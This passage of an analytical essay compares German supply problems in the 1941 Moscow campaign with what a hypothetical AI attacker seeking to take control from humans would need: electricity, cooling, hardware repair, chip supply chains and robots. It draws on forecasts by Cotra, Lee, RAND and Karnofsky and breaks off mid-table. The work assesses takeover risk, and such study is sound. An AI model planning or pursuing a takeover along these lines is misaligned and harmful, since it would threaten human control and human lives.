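After mid-August, however, the German army won two of the largest encirclement battles of the war, at Kiev and Vyazma. An army that can do this has more strength than it needs to hold its ground, so by Clausewitz's definition its attack has not culminated. Maye argues from the success of Typhoon's first weeks that the offensive had not culminated by the end of September. Stahel's date is easier to defend as a culminating point of victory, a concept von Kirchbach applies to a whole war. The Red Army lost most of the troops facing Army Group Centre in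 October and still found new armies to replace them.

The attack on Moscow stopped at the end of October. Stahel writes in his book on the battle that the November offensive used up the army group's last reserves of men and supplies just to get near the city. Ammunition deliveries support the October date. Monthly totals for the eastern front in *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, apparently from the German official history, fall from 118,855 tons in August to 90,563 in October and 68,035 in November. The August total is only about half of the armies' usage as Halder recorded it, so it may leave out some deliveries, but the decline is large enough to matter.

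In early December the Soviet command was still holding back five reserve armies, so a German breakthrough at Moscow would have met fresh troops. Stahel accepts that the fighting on the roads to the city was desperate, but the older view goes further and holds that Germany came close to winning. The historian Richard Overy describes the Soviet line at Moscow as "held by the finest of margins", and sees the war turning from rapid conquest to attrition only with the Soviet attack of 5 December. The American journalist Edgar Snow helped to establish this view by writing that Moscow's defenders held up the panzers for the few hours that Siberian troops needed to reach the city.

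These dates can all be right, because an army can lose the ability to win a war before it loses the ability to advance, and can still hold its ground after losing both. By Clausewitz's definition, the attack on Moscow probably culminated in November. At the start of that month, the army group might have been able to hold a shorter line, with several weeks to dig in before the Soviet reserves were ready. By 5 December it had used those weeks to attack. Maye quotes a more pessimistic judgement, that building a defensive line 600 miles from the army's bases would have been as hard as continuing to attack. If that judgement is right, the attack had already culminated by the time the chiefs of staff met at Orsha.

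### Stolfi's case for attacking in August

Stolfi disputes the August date, since he thinks Germany could have won the war that month. In *Barbarossa Revisited*, Stolfi (1982) challenged a Soviet interpretation that the country's natural strengths and Communist leadership had made Soviet victory certain from the start. In his later book *Hitler's Panzers East*, he argued that Army Group Centre could have rested and built up stocks from about 5 August, attacked on 13 August and taken Moscow around 28 August.

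He examines the troops' strength in a chapter called *German Casualties and Tank Losses*. German casualties on the whole front had reached 179,500 by 2 August. The army had expected 275,000 by the end of August and had that many replacements ready. On 23 August, after several more battles, Guderian's eight divisions still averaged 12,543 men, about 80 per cent of the average division's strength in June.

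Stolfi's estimate of German casualties in August is too low. He puts the total from June to the end of August at about 257,000, apparently for the campaign as the army wanted to fight it. Up to 2 August the Germans had lost about 4,300 men a day, and at that rate the total would have reached 303,000 by the end of the month, more than the available replacements. For his figure to hold, losses would have had to fall to about 2,700 a day during an attack on Moscow. They averaged 5,600 a day between early August and 1 November, although Stolfi could reply that many of those men fell in battles he would have avoided.

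Stolfi's tank figures are also optimistic, but less so. Army Group Centre began with 1,780 battle tanks. Stolfi assumes that 65 per cent of them, or 1,157, would have been running on 13 August, and that Army Group North could have lent another 390. On 4 August, Guderian and Hermann Hoth, who commanded the other panzer group, estimated that they would have 50 and 60 per cent of their tanks respectively. Across the whole front, 50 per cent of tanks were available that day and 47 per cent a month later, so repairs hardly kept up with breakdowns. At 50 per cent, Army Group Centre would have had 890 tanks. That would still have been a strong force, and Stolfi is right that tank losses alone did not rule out an attack.

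Stolfi's case is weakest on Soviet strength. He relies on German intelligence estimates that the Soviet forces facing Army Group Centre in early August had shrunk to about half the army group's strength. Yet by 11 August Halder had already counted 360 Soviet divisions. Stolfi also attributes the loss of 3,273 Soviet tanks to the two panzer groups, but he gets about half of that number by assuming that the Red Army lost the same share of its tanks around Smolensk as at Minsk.

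### Whether the trucks could have reached Moscow

Stolfi's supply argument starts from Wagner's finding of 15 July that Army Group Centre could supply 17 divisions in an attack on Moscow. Stolfi goes further than Wagner and argues that by mid-August, with about 24 trains a day and railheads at Orsha and Smolensk, the whole army group could have advanced.

With the 30,700 tons of truck capacity in working order in July, the truck formula gives these deliveries at the end of the journey:

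| Railhead | Distance to Moscow | Trucks drive 300 km a day | 200 km a day | 100 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsk | 670 km | 6,900 t | 4,600 t | 2,300 t |
| Orsha | 520 km | 8,900 t | 5,900 t | 3,000 t |
| Smolensk | 400 km | 11,500 t | 7,700 t | 3,800 t |

Wagner's 17 divisions needed about 4,000 tonnes a day, which the trucks could have brought from Minsk by driving about 175 km a day. The trains were the bigger problem in July. The 14 trains a day that Gercke had promised would have carried 6,300 tonnes, so supplying the attack would have left 2,300 tonnes for the rest of the army group. Those roughly 33 divisions needed about 7,800 tonnes a day while they fought off Soviet attacks around Smolensk, so they would have received less than a third of what they needed.

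By mid-August the number of trains arriving had risen to 24 a day. They carried 10,800 tonnes, about nine-tenths of what 50 divisions needed, but the army group was still unloading them at Orsha. If the trucks managed 200 km a day, supplying 17 divisions at Moscow would have taken two-thirds of their usable capacity. The rest could have carried about 5,800 tonnes a day to the divisions near Smolensk, three-quarters of what they needed. A smaller attack was therefore just about possible, if the German divisions defending the Smolensk area could manage with that shortfall.

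By this calculation, the trucks could not have supplied the whole army group. Fifty divisions needed about 11,900 tonnes a day, and trucks running from Orsha could have delivered half of that if they covered 200 km a day, or three-quarters if they covered 300. The haul would have been shorter at the start of the advance, and by 28 August trains could unload at Smolensk. But the army group had almost no stocks to cover the shortfall, because it was using nearly everything that arrived. A contributor to the same forum thread reports that the army's own supply branch warned it could meet just over half the army group's needs for the first two weeks of an advance from Smolensk to Moscow, and only 10 to 20 per cent afterwards. The contributor cites no document, but the first figure agrees with the formula's result for 200 km a day.

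In *The World Will Hold Its Breath* (1999), Hooker, a US Army officer, defends Stolfi with a different argument. He asks how Bock could advance through mud and snow in the autumn if supply had prevented an advance on dry roads in August. He adds that the supply services supported a panzer group on its drive to Ukraine and back. In the first half of October the leading panzer divisions covered some 200 km, although the army group had fewer trucks than in August, so it could probably have advanced that far earlier.

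But by October the railhead had moved from Orsha to Smolensk, more trains were arriving, and the army group had spent several weeks building up stocks. It also had a third panzer group. The march to Ukraine is evidence that Wagner's smaller attack was feasible, since most of the army group stood still while Guderian drove south. Hooker puts the distance left to Moscow at 125 miles (200 km), but the German line east of Smolensk was about 300 km from the city.

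An attacking force small enough to supply would have had trouble protecting its flanks. A corridor 300 km long has 600 km of flank. In December, Bock's Second Army held its front with one division for every 40 km and had no reserves. Even at that density, the corridor would have needed 15 divisions, almost the entire attacking force in Wagner's plan. The Soviet Southwest Front, with more than 600,000 men, stood to the south. The Germans destroyed it only because Hitler turned the panzers towards Kiev. Infantry from Smolensk could have guarded part of the corridor, but the trucks would then have had to supply those divisions further forward as well.

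### What the capture of Moscow would have changed

Hooker thinks that if the Germans had taken Moscow at the end of August, they would have ended organised Soviet resistance in Europe and might have brought down Stalin's government.

His best argument is that the main railway lines met in Moscow, and without them the Soviet command would have struggled to move reserves between the northern and southern fronts. Weapons and Warfare calls the turn to Kiev a terrible mistake for the same reason. Trains could have used longer routes further east, but there were fewer of those routes, and the Soviet counter-offensive of December depended on moving armies by rail close behind the front.

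The economic argument is weaker. Hooker writes that a fifth of Soviet heavy industry was in and around Moscow. But by November the Soviet Union had lost well over half of its coal and steel capacity, mostly in the south, and it kept fighting. If the panzers had gone to Moscow, Army Group South would have advanced without their help, and the Soviets might have kept the coal and steel of the Donets Basin for longer. Stolfi also claims that T-34 tanks came largely from Moscow factories, but most came from Kharkov and Stalingrad.

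Nobody can test the claim that Stalin's government would have collapsed if Moscow had fallen. Hooker supports it by citing the millions of people who had reasons to hate Stalin after the famine and the purges. Stahel counters that the Germans murdered prisoners and civilians, which the Soviet press publicised and which made people more determined to resist. Russia also did not make peace when Napoleon occupied Moscow in 1812, but Hooker answers that the city mattered far more in 1941 and that Stalin would have had to sacrifice his remaining armies to defend it.

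This last point is serious because a Soviet army that stands and fights is easier to encircle. But the German troops would then have had to hold Moscow through the autumn while supplied from a railhead 400 km away, with Soviet armies on both sides of their corridor. Stolfi makes a reasonable case that part of Army Group Centre could have reached the city. He and Hooker have much less evidence that reaching it would have won the war.

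### The generals' memoirs as evidence

Many German generals told a story close to Stolfi's after the war. Günther Blumentritt, the chief of staff of Fourth Army, wrote that Germany's hopes of knocking out Russia in 1941 had failed "at the very last minute". Others blamed Hitler for wasting the time they needed. These men had lost the war and wanted to protect their reputations, so Stahel treats their memoirs differently from papers written in 1941. He uses the memoirs critically and looks for supporting evidence, but he does not exclude them, since they are sometimes the only record of an event. An American reviewer of Stahel's book calls several of the memoirs thoroughly dishonest.

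Documents from 1941 support the generals on one point, that they recommended attacking Moscow and Hitler overruled them. In a memorandum for Hitler of 18 August, which Hooker quotes, the Army High Command argued that the army group had to concentrate on Moscow alone and that the weather would prevent it from attacking after October. The memorandum does not show that this advice was right, and the generals had been badly wrong about the Red Army in June.

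It also makes their conduct in November harder to excuse. The high command had warned in August that an offensive could not continue past October, but Halder pressed for one in mid-November. Stahel notes that no one admits personal responsibility for these decisions in the memoirs.

Hooker uses this kind of evidence too freely. To show that German intelligence considered Moscow decisive, he cites the memoirs of Reinhard Gehlen, who took over the army's intelligence section for the eastern front only in 1942. He also calls the quality of Hitler's military advice "uniformly high", though the same advisers had told Hitler that the campaign would last 14 weeks at most.

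### Weighing the causes

Supply carried Army Group Centre about as far as the planners had said it would. They had prepared for two major battles, the second around Smolensk, and the Germans had won both by 5 August. Over the next ten days the army group received about 23 trains a day, against a planned 24. It still ran short because the Red Army kept fighting and the planners had made no detailed arrangements for a third battle. If the Red Army had been as small and brittle as they believed, the same trucks and trains might have been enough.

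One forum contributor takes this further, and too far, by calling the German supply position irrelevant. He argues that the German army could only have gone deep into the country in pursuit of a beaten enemy, and the Red Army was not beaten. But supply also affected the Germans' chances of beating it. Every trainload of ammunition used in defence around Smolensk delayed the next attack, and the Soviet command used the delay to bring up new troops.

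Hooker quotes van Creveld as having no doubt that the supply situation ruled out an advance on Moscow by the end of August. Van Creveld puts much of the blame on distance and the shortage of vehicles, whereas Davie blames the low capacity of the railways and the way the army ran them. For August, the plan is more to blame than the men running the trains, since they almost met its target. If the line had carried 36 trains a day, the capacity the Germans aimed for in 1942, the extra 12 would have brought 5,400 tonnes a day. In three weeks the army group could have stockpiled enough to supply 17 divisions for four weeks. But if the whole army group had advanced, the trucks would have been the next limit. Davie's explanation is stronger for the winter, because the Germans had few working engine depots and the frost then disabled most of their locomotives.

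Transport explains less of the shortage of men, because Germany did not have enough trained men to send. By 1 November the Germans had 686,000 casualties, 411,000 more than the replacements they had ready for the summer, though some of the wounded had returned to duty. Assuming 1,000 men per train, moving 411,000 would have taken four or five trains a day from August to October. This would have hurt the armies' supply, but it would not have been impossible. Halder expected the shortage of men to last through 1942.

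The Red Army also had serious supply problems. Davie (2024) describes its supply record in the Far East, Poland and Finland before the war as poor, and its performance in the first months of 1941 as little better. The Red Army stopped the Germans mainly because it kept bringing new divisions to the front. Hooker counts 40 fresh Siberian divisions at Moscow, while Maye puts the number transferred from the Far East at about 20. Even 20 would have been a large addition when Bock had no reserves left.

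Hitler made the shortages worse, but by less than the memoirs suggest. The U.S. Army history lists two directives and a supplement between 19 July and 12 August, then his decision of 20 August to turn the panzers away from Moscow. Much of this argument took place while the army group was still fighting at Smolensk and could not have moved on. Stolfi's hypothetical attack would have begun on 13 August and Guderian started south on 25 August, so indecision caused a delay of at most 12 days. The operation at Kiev delayed the attack on Moscow for another five weeks, but it also removed the largest threat to its southern flank. Hitler's refusal to release new tanks is easier to criticise, since it kept hundreds of them away from the front without any benefit there.

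The importance of supply therefore changed during the campaign. In August, supply shortages were the main reason Army Group Centre could not go on to Moscow in full strength. In October, bad roads cut deliveries when the Soviet line was weakest, which probably did more than any other supply failure to save Moscow. By late November, more trains were arriving, and German losses of men and vehicles and the arrival of Soviet reserves explain more of the outcome. Better supply might have brought the Germans to the city, but they would still have lacked the soldiers to surround it and hold off the Soviet armies behind it.

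### The 1942 offensive as a check

Germany attacked again on 28 June 1942, but only in the south, towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus oilfields. Davie puts the truck reserve's capacity at 20,000 tonnes by then. If every truck ran 300 km a day, the reserve could deliver 7,500 tonnes a day over 400 km, enough to fully supply about 32 divisions. At 200 km a day, it could supply 21. If the 20,000 tonnes was the total for the whole eastern front, the Germans could not have supplied three advancing army groups even on good roads. They also lacked the men and tanks to attack everywhere, so supply was only one reason for choosing a single sector.

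The railways had improved by 1942, when an average of 108 train pairs a day crossed the border, more than twice the number in the last weeks of 1941. If poor railways had been the main cause of failure in 1941, a narrower offensive with more trains behind it should have had a much better chance of success. The Germans did get a long way, taking the ruined oilfield at Maykop on 9 August and reaching the edge of Stalingrad, about 600 km east of Kharkov, two weeks later.

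They then ran into much the same trouble as before. Fuel ran short at the end of the long haul into the Caucasus, while new Soviet divisions kept arriving at Stalingrad. Romanian, Italian and Hungarian armies guarded much of the long northern flank because Germany had too few divisions of its own. On 19 November the Red Army broke through the Romanians north-west of the city, and the next day it also attacked to the south. Within days it had surrounded the German Sixth Army.

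The comparison between the two campaigns is imperfect, because in 1942 Hitler sent his forces towards two distant objectives at once and the Red Army was better led and equipped than the year before. But the 1942 offensive also overreached, with twice the rail traffic and a third of the truck capacity of 1941. This counts against explaining the 1941 defeat by the railways alone. It also makes the corridor to Moscow in Stolfi's scenario look more dangerous, since Sixth Army was at the end of a similar corridor in 1942.

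## What an AI attacker would need in order to keep operating

The German army brought most of its fuel and ammunition from home and weakened as its supply lines grew longer. An AI attacker, meaning one or more AI systems that try on their own account to take control from humans by force or sabotage, would have a different supply problem. Its software could be sent across an ocean in minutes, but it would run only on computers that stay in one place and depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. An attack that killed or scattered those people could cut off the attacker's own supplies.

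The largest AI systems run in data centres, on servers that typically hold eight graphics processing units (GPUs) each, the chips that do most of the calculation. Servers linked to work on one task form a cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects GPUs, names OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the companies racing to build single clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, so a cluster of 100,000 is a realistic example.

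### Electricity, cooling and fuel

An H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 0.7 kW at full load. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that, which is an assumed but reasonable figure, the cluster needs

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW,

day and night. That is about as much as 115,000 American homes use.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Pumps and fans have to remove it continuously, because uncooled chips slow down or switch off within minutes. Many data centres cool by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.4 million joules, so removing all the heat this way would take about 5,000 tonnes of water a day. Sealed cooling systems need far less water but more electricity.

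If the grid fails, batteries power the site until diesel generators start. Operators commonly keep enough diesel on site for a day or two. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, the example cluster would burn 840,000 litres a day, or about 700 tonnes. A German fuel train in 1941 carried 335 tonnes, so the site would need two of those trains a day. Companies are now building data centres of about one gigawatt. Each would burn about 5,000 tonnes a day, half of what all the German armies in the east needed in late September 1941.

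The cluster could run without fuel deliveries if it had 560 MW of solar panels in a sunny place and enough batteries for the night. Panels there produce on average about a quarter of their rated output. Few large data centres have anything like this. Most depend on a grid whose staff balance supply and demand, deliver fuel to power stations and repair lines after storms.

### How often the hardware fails

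In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. A single failure can stop a large training job because all the GPUs work on the same calculation and wait for each other at every step. Engineers then restart the job from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, collects other records. If failures happen independently and at the same rate per GPU, they can be scaled to the example cluster:

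| Cluster | Time between failures | Scaled to 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 992 GPUs training Meta's older model OPT-175B | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| 16,384 GPUs training Llama 3 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| A 3,000-GPU cluster at its best | 56.6 hours | 1.7 hours |

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a paper on training with 504 GPUs, cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000. This agrees so well with the Llama 3 record that it may come from the same data. *MCCL* cites another estimate, which assumes that each link between a server and its network switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, the first would fail after

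5 × 8,760 hours ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

Real links last much longer. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Alibaba found that 0.057 per cent of links failed each month. At that rate the cluster would lose about two links a day instead of two an hour.

Many interrupted jobs resume on the same hardware after a restart, and others stop because of software, so a failure every half hour does not mean that the cluster loses a server every half hour. These records do show how much attention a cluster needs. Newer chips may need more of it than older ones, since H100s go less than a third as long between memory errors as the A100s that preceded them.

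### A cluster without repairs or new parts

The failure rates in IBM's own AI clusters are a better measure of hardware loss. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, puts them at 2 to 5 per cent a month and reports that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

The following example makes these assumptions:

- The cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers.
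- IBM's rate applies to servers, stays constant, and every failure is permanent.
- A failed server takes all eight of its GPUs out of use.
- Nobody repairs anything or brings new parts.
- Electricity, cooling and the network keep working.

If a share *r* of the working servers fails each month, the share still working after *n* months is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The last two rows of the table assume instead that each failure ruins only one GPU, and that a crew with no new parts moves the seven good ones into other damaged servers.

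| | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of servers fail a month, no repairs | 98% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% of servers fail a month, no repairs | 95% | 74% | 54% |
| 2%, with salvaged GPUs | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |
| 5%, with salvaged GPUs | 99% | 96% | 93% |

After a year without repairs, between 54,000 and 78,000 of the cluster's GPUs would still be running. German trucks wore out much faster. In November 1941, five months into the invasion, fewer than a third of the army's vehicles were in good order. After the same time, 77 per cent of the cluster would still work, even at the failure rate that gives the 54,000 figure.

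The real loss could be smaller, because operators also take out of use servers that are only slow or look likely to fail, as *From Detection to Recovery* explains. It could be larger, because pumps, power supplies and switches also wear out and can stop many servers at once. The salvage rows are optimistic because they assume that only GPUs break and that every working GPU fits in another server.

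The surviving servers would be more useful for running AI systems than for training new ones. If one copy of a system fits on one server, the cluster would start with 12,500 copies and have between 6,800 and 9,800 left after a year, each working as well as before. A large training job would keep stopping as servers failed. The people training OPT-175B spent 56 per cent of the time dealing with failures, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* cites.

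Spare servers can delay the decline. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from Delta, an American research computer, to estimate that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cover GPU failures. Without repairs, the example cluster would use up a 20 per cent reserve in about nine months at the lower failure rate and three and a half months at the higher rate. A 5 per cent reserve would last one to two and a half months.

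Repairing the servers would take few people. Between 250 and 625 servers would fail in the first month. If each took a technician four hours to repair, the work would occupy 6 to 16 people full time. A small crew that could only swap parts would keep most of the cluster running for a year. The electricity supply depends on many more people and would fail much sooner.

### Where replacement parts come from

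GPUs last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. To replace them at that age, the example cluster would need 14,000 to 20,000 new GPUs a year. Making them involves mines, chemical plants and factories on several continents.

Chip production starts with very pure quartz, which refiners turn into silicon. Other firms grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into wafers. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on each wafer in hundreds of steps that take several months. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Another plant has to join the memory and processor into one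 package before it can go into a server.

The power supply also needs replacement parts. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, are built to order from special steel and copper wire, and buyers often wait two years or more. A transformer can last for decades, so an isolated data centre might never need a new one, but one could also fail in the first week and cut off the power. ZNetwork, a political website, estimates that new data centres need 30,000 tons of copper per gigawatt. It also describes dependence on helium and on the sulphur that mines use to process ore. The article is a weak source for exact amounts, but these materials illustrate how many industries must keep working for a fab to produce a chip.

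Much of the knowledge in these industries exists only in people's heads. The journalist Timothy B. Lee illustrates this in a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them.

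Cotra replies that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, since they cannot get enough chips from TSMC. She also expects future AI to learn an unfamiliar job by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first. Her point about incentives is stronger for the fab than for its suppliers, because fewer companies would profit from automating an obscure chemical plant. For jobs at such plants, her argument relies on general-purpose robots.

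AI systems currently need people to replace failed servers, maintain power lines, repair fab machines, and work in mines and on building sites. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain them. Lee agrees that the number is large because the jobs are so scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, someone has to be there to fix the machines when they break, because software in a data centre can give instructions but cannot do the physical work.

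### Industrial and humanoid robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier (IFR 2026). At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. More than 600,000 were installed during 2025. The count covers programmable arms and similar machines that move along at least three axes. Most are fixed to a factory floor and repeat the same few movements, so they cannot move to another machine and repair it.

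Even where robots are most common, people greatly outnumber them. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about nine people per robot. The world average is 152, or about 66 people per robot. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and the largest group, 117,000, were for moving goods.

Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, could in principle use the tools and buildings that people use. Makers shipped only tens of thousands in the first half of 2026, and the counts differ:

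- 19,100, according to the research firm Smart Analytics Global, cited in An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper article.
- More than 22,000, by Counterpoint Research's count in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).
- Nearly 25,000, by the market research firm IDC's count in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).
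- More than 40,000 from China alone, according to the head of a Chinese industry body quoted by 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

Part of the difference may come from what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects that its rival AgiBot counts wheeled robots as humanoids.

Few of these machines do the kind of work that a power grid or a fab needs. According to Counterpoint figures in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 33.6 per cent are for entertainment, 27 per cent for research and collecting training data, 19 per cent for guiding people in public places, 12.8 per cent for manufacturing and 4.9 per cent for logistics. If those shares apply to the 22,000 robots, about 3,900 went to factories and warehouses in six months. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial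 uses at more than 70 per cent, but "commercial" may include shows and guiding. An ninh Thủ đô also reports that relatively few humanoids do economically useful work yet.

Lee and Cotra disagree about why. Lee emphasises the human body, which can work for decades and heal small injuries, and the hand, which has many touch sensors and can grip a fragile object with just enough force. Cotra thinks robots lack good control more than good hands, and that better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful. Both would watch how fast robot hands improve. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* supports some of Lee's caution, since it says humanoids meant to fill labour gaps still have to match human dexterity and productivity at acceptable maintenance costs.

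A simple projection shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose the AI supply chain needs 20 million humanoids, a number from the low end of Cotra's guess. If makers ship 50,000 in 2026 and double their output every year, the total would pass 20 million in 2034. Smart Analytics Global forecasts slower growth, from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030. If that trend continued, the total would pass 20 million in 2036. Both dates assume that no robot wears out and that each one replaces a person, which no robot on sale today can do across such a range of jobs.

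### How fast robots could build robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He thinks current systems are not close to this.

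Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. A car factory, for example, buys steel, the steel mill buys electricity and ore, and the power station buys turbines. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. In Binder's model, robots and computer chips replace human labour, and the economy has to make those too. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they produce.

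Using tables for 402 American industries in 2017, he finds that output could double roughly every year. With construction time included, it would still double in well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Growth is much slower today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories are of little use without workers.

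Robots are a small share of the total cost, so making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. This partly answers Lee's objection that robots break down too often, because a robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much for each year of work. If Binder's robots were expected to last ten years, his result could still hold for robots that last one year, but not for robots that last only a week, as in Lee's example, which would cost some 500 times as much for each year of work.

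The first few years would be slower, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, which uses 71 broader sectors, overall production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought, a research organisation that published an interview with Binder about this work, describes his main result as roughly annual doubling, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Raw materials are not a hard limit in his analysis.

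The estimate has two important gaps when applied to an AI attacker. It requires a complete economy from the first year of doubling, with every industry present in the right proportions, and a group of data centres with a few robot factories would lack most of those industries. An attacker would also depend on people for any task that only they could do. Binder argues that a few such tasks would not slow growth much. He calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But if that task included repairing lithography machines, chip production would stop soon after people stopped repairing them.

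### What analysts say about AI without people

RAND, an American research organisation, examined in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or gases that heat the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, lists four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

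The last requirement matters because the AI would have to keep working long enough to reach the survivors of its first attack. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. In the disease scenario, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concludes that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". RAND does not treat this as a permanent obstacle, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

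RAND's requirement concerns extinction and applies less to an attack that leaves people alive. Cotra makes this distinction in a January 2026 essay, where she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. This is a higher standard than self-sustaining AI, which only has to maintain and replace its power supply, chips and machines without willing human labour. She writes that AI systems could control the world while still depending on people for some physical work.

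Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years below 10 per cent, gives 50 years as his median, and allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He points to small delivery robots, which worked well six years ago but still have not spread everywhere because of repairs, labour and thin profits. Cotra's forecast also includes a route without large robots, in which very capable AI directs laboratory work on tiny, perhaps partly biological, machines that copy themselves. Lee expects such machines to take decades to develop.

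AI Impacts adds that an AI with the right robots might still be unable to run the whole chain with them. Most people have hands capable of assembling lithography machines, but very few know how. An AI would have to test its skills by making chips and running a power grid before it could be confident of surviving alone. One reader objected that the essay overstates the difficulty by overlooking obvious ways an AI could reduce these problems.

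Cotra and Lee agree that fewer people will be necessary as automation spreads. They also expect an intermediate stage in which AI directs people through cameras and earpieces, so that workers can do physical tasks with little training. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, although it would still take far more than a thousand people. Cotra thinks the exact number matters a great deal, because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of helpers might find enough willing people or force enough people to help. She wants someone to map the whole chain and count how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems.

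## Whether an AI attack would run out of strength

The German army's most basic supply problem was that its front line moved away from its depots. An AI attacker would have no such front line, but distance is only one of the seven reasons Clausewitz gives for an attack losing strength. Several of the others would affect an attacker that runs on computers other people maintain.

### Clausewitz's causes of weakening

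The German army had to leave men in the districts it took. An AI attacker could ignore most territory, since it has no use for farmland, but it would have to control data centres, power stations and eventually chip factories. It could copy software onto another computer without taking troops from elsewhere, but to keep people out of the building that houses the computer, it would have to divert robots, weapons or human guards from other places.

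An AI attacker would find it harder to guard its supply lines than the Germans did. Clausewitz calls the country on either side of a supply route the army's strategic flanks, and notes that even a small raid on a long, thinly guarded line can have some effect. The German flanks grew longer as the army advanced, but an AI attacker's power lines, cables, water pipes and access roads would run through country full of its opponents from the first day. A few people with access to a substation could switch off a whole data centre.

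Losses in action would matter much less as long as the hardware survived. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the grant-maker and writer Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

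10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for 300 million copies working for a year each, or about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

An H100 GPU does at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so by Karnofsky's assumption it could run ten copies. The 300 million copies would then need 30 million GPUs and about 42 GW of electricity, or 2.4 billion GPUs if each copy filled an eight-GPU server. An attacker could replace a deleted copy in minutes, but could not replace a wrecked data centre that quickly.

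Identical copies of an AI also have the same weaknesses, so a security fix or detection method that works against one copy probably works against all of them. By contrast, frostbite in the winter of 1941 could cripple one German division while its neighbour was still fit to fight.

Distance from the depots hardly affects software. Spare parts would still travel by ship and truck, but they would not have to travel farther as the attack spread.

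The rough equivalent of a fortress is a group of computers or people that the attacker cannot reach through a network, such as an isolated military system or a site with its own generators. Clausewitz reckons that an army has to leave at least twice a garrison's strength in front of a fortress near its supply route. No such ratio exists for computers, but the defenders have somewhere to organise a recovery as long as these isolated places hold out.

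Software does not tire or relax after a victory, so slackening effort would be less of a problem for an AI attacker than for a human army. Desertion by allies is harder to judge. Copies of one system might keep cooperating, but systems from rival companies might stop, and human helpers could change sides. Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not protect anyone if the systems worked together against people. But he says he is assuming this cooperation, and he leaves the reasons for it to other essays.

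In a separate essay on the culminating point of victory, Clausewitz adds that an attack also weakens because other states come to the defender's aid and the defender himself makes a greater effort. He notes that an advancing army can gain strength too, because it captures some of the enemy's resources, and the enemy becomes disorganised and may lose heart. Whether an AI attack ran out of strength would depend largely on whether the weakening effects grew faster than the strengthening ones.

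### Four sources of supply

An attacker can carry supplies along, receive them from home, seize them or produce them on the spot.

| Source | German army in 1941 | AI attacker without its own industry |
|---|---|---|
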